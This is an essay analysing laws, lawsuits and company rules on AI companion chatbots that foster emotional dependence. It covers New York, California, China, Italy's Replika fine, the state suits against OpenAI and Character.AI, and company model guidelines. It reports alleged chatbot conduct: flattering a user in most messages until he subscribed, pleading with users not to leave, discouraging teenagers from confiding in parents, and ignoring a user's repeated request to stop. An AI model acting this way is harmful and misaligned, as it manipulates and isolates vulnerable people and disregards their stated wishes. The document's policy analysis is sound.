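New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction (though they need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a long one. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

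California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar aims. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

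Neither law stops a chatbot from telling an adult "Please don't leave, I need you!", provided it has made the required disclosure. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that passage before passing the bill. The passage might have covered the "I miss you" notification, but its wording was so broad that it might also have covered a cheerful question about Tuesday's job interview.

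China has dealt with dependence more directly. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or inducing dependence, and from using "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companion services had to offer an easy way to exit without obstructing users who wanted to leave. The final rules may differ in detail, but under the draft's wording, a chatbot's plea for a departing user to stay would be hard to defend even if it harmed nobody.

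The Chinese approach has drawbacks for users. A provider would have to assess users' emotions and reliance from their private conversations to intervene when someone became too dependent. The draft also barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users. Some widows would welcome that protection, but others would resent the regulator for forbidding them to talk to an imitation of their husband.

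### The fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has made a finding against a companion app rather than only accusing it. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, didn't adequately inform them about the processing, and had no effective way to check their age.

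These findings concern consent to the use of data and the vulnerability of children, not manipulation. Luka could have satisfied the authority on these points by fixing its privacy notice and age checks, even if its chatbot still told adults every evening that it missed them.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American states have gone further in their accusations. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. It was the first state lawsuit over harm by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies about flattering and delusional replies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the letter also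 raised unhealthy emotional dependence and mentioned at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI may continue despite the company's bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, but a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer laws. It may still struggle to collect any money.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Much of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is about violence, suicide and unreliable advice, but part of it is about how ChatGPT builds a relationship with users. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people, imitate empathy and keep suggesting new topics. Longer conversations allegedly gave the company more training data and led users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The state also objects that ChatGPT's memory, which was on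 by default, helped it simulate a personal connection.

One of Florida's examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a great mathematical discovery and told him he would need a paid plan to develop it. He subscribed at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages to him.

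Florida uses several legal theories, which rely on different concepts:

| Theory | Concept | What Florida alleges about ChatGPT's design |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | Deception | Words such as "I" and emotional language falsely suggest human characteristics |
| Unconscionable practice | Consent and vulnerability | Users must accept the terms without a fair chance to understand the product, and some features promote compulsive use by children |
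| Negligence | Harm | OpenAI failed to design and test the product with reasonable care |
| Design defect | Harm | The product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and its risks outweigh its benefits |

Florida's better argument about ChatGPT's use of "I" is that users who know it is software may still believe that they are talking to an aware intelligence. The theory looks weak if it means that people mistake ChatGPT for a person, because nearly everyone knows that it is not one. The allegation about compulsive use covers only children, as does the separate count of unfair practices, which rests on the collection of children's data and not on how ChatGPT talks.

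Florida also says OpenAI designed the flattery to manipulate people, whereas OpenAI has said that the flattering update of April 2025 was an accident. The state may not have to prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate anyone, because under its consumer law a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

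Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety it did not deliver. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends the same things.

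Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are asking courts to order stronger protections for users, along with civil penalties and damages. But winning on the main charge might not change how ChatGPT talks, because if the offence is a false promise of safety, OpenAI could partly fix it by promising less.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls, and that ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. The company also says, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or getting things done. These figures are reasonable evidence that the typical teenager doesn't depend on ChatGPT. We can learn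 little from them about the heaviest users, because a small group could talk to it for hours without raising the average above 15 minutes.

The claims in the suits remain allegations, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stresses, and a settlement would not establish the facts. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add protections for children, which ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media without a final ruling on those claims. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects Florida's case to matter whether or not the state wins. He thinks it gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and gives lawmakers examples of what they might ban.

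### The free-speech objection

Any American law that limits what a chatbot can write will face the objection that it restricts speech. The First Amendment protects even unpleasant fiction, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The court rejected the state's argument that games deserved less protection because players take part in them. A company could likewise argue that the First Amendment protects an interactive role-play in which a vampire begs the user to stay.

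Character.AI used a free-speech defence when the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued it over his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

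It would be odd to treat a novelist's words as speech but not a chatbot's similar words, at least when a user has asked for a story. The free-speech objection is therefore strong against a law banning warm or possessive characters. It is weaker against a rule on deception, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. A company comes close to making such a claim when it has its chatbot plead loneliness to sell extra messages.

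Lawmakers could also regulate how users leave a chatbot conversation, without regulating what the chatbot says. For example, they could require a button that ends the session at once and stops further messages until the user returns. A chatbot character could still beg the user to stay, but the user would no longer have to read it. American regulators already police how companies handle subscription cancellations. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

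### The argument for a duty of care

Rules about particular features go out of date quickly, because a company banned from sending "I miss you" can send "Guess what I did today" instead. Some campaigners therefore want a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) makes this case for children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It wants Congress to require such tests, make companies publish the results, and let courts hold them to account afterwards. It argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because companies can quietly drop them and teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta was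 training chatbots to message users first. The stated aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention", which is also the reasoning behind the "I miss you" notification.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For the goodbye plea, B is small, since a fixed goodnight message would do. Even a modest risk of harm would seem to justify that.

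The difficulty is estimating the loss, L. Courts readily put a value on a broken leg, but American negligence law is reluctant to compensate people for emotional harm without physical injury, and it has no obvious way to value a year of slightly greater loneliness. Florida argues that OpenAI already owes a duty of care under existing law, but its examples are mostly deaths and violence. A new statute would have to name emotional dependence as a harm before the duty could help an ordinary user much.

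A broad duty to prevent attachment could also make companies too cautious. If they risked a lawsuit whenever a user became attached, their safest policy would be to turn lonely people away or answer them coldly. A duty to test features and remove the ones that obstruct users' own decisions would be less likely to have that effect.

### What companies have promised

Some companies have written stricter rules for themselves than any American law imposes. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, a document it uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance" and should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. The constitution accepts reliance in some cases, depending largely on whether people "would endorse this reliance on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude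 should provide it and also help the person find support elsewhere.

The constitution also tells Claude to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". This rule is close to the trickery account of manipulation, and it rules out a plea based on imaginary loneliness. It allows a warm tone, as well as a clingy character in a story the user has set up.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has had a section headed "Respect real-world ties" since October 2025. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A chatbot that told a user it was all they had would go against this guidance, and one that pleaded with a user to stay probably would too, but a friendly greeting would not.

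OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, meaning signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 150,000 in every hundred million, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. On a set of difficult conversations, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. The company said it would add the test to its standard checks before releasing a model. OpenAI designed the test and decided what counted as a good answer, so the result shows that the model had moved closer to the company's own standard.

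Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version for 2027.

Outside measurements are scarce and often out of date. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 emotionally loaded prompts to four models, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Those models came out before the rules described here, so the results provide a baseline but do not test compliance. On a different problem, Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because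 it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

Company rules cover what a model writes, but a separate team may decide when to send notifications and how to measure the app's success. A company can also change its own rules at any time without asking the users who relied on them.

### Adults who keep coming back

The table shows how the main rules would probably treat four of the five features when the user is an adult. It leaves out the nine o'clock check-in because none of these rules gives a company a reason to remove it.

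| Rule | Goodbye plea | "I miss you" notification | Warm tone and memory by default | Claim to need the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Almost certainly allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| US law on deception and unfairness | Open to challenge, but the injury is hard to prove | Open to challenge if it misleads people | Allowed, unless the company sells it as real care | The easiest to challenge |
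| New York and California companion laws | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure |
| China's draft rules | Banned if it obstructs leaving | Doubtful if it encourages dependence | Allowed, unless dependence is a design goal | Doubtful, as a possible emotional trap |
| Anthropic's constitution | Ruled out, except in role-play | Ruled out if Claude writes it | Allowed | Ruled out, except in role-play |
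| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably ruled out | Probably ruled out if the model writes it | Allowed | Ruled out if it encourages reliance |

In the West, an adult whom a chatbot gradually encourages to return has little specific protection. She already knows the chatbot is software, so a disclosure gives her no new information. She is over 18 and not suicidal, so the strictest duties do not apply. No single evening harms her significantly. The companies with the most explicit promises make general-purpose assistants, and those promises do not bind the companion apps in which researchers found the most pleas.

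A private lawsuit may test how far existing law can help such a person. Rita Chesterton began asking ChatGPT about autism after her therapist suggested she might be on the spectrum. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, she alleges that it flattered her into emotional dependence and that she ended up talking to it day and night. She also says she repeatedly asked it to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them.

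If that is true, Chesterton had stated her limit and the product did not keep to it, so a court could see what went wrong without a theory of healthy attachment. She would still have to show that this broke a law and injured her. State investigators may address the problem before a court does. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes an inquiry, led by New York and California, that covers older people as well as children and includes user engagement among its subjects. OpenAI says it is cooperating.
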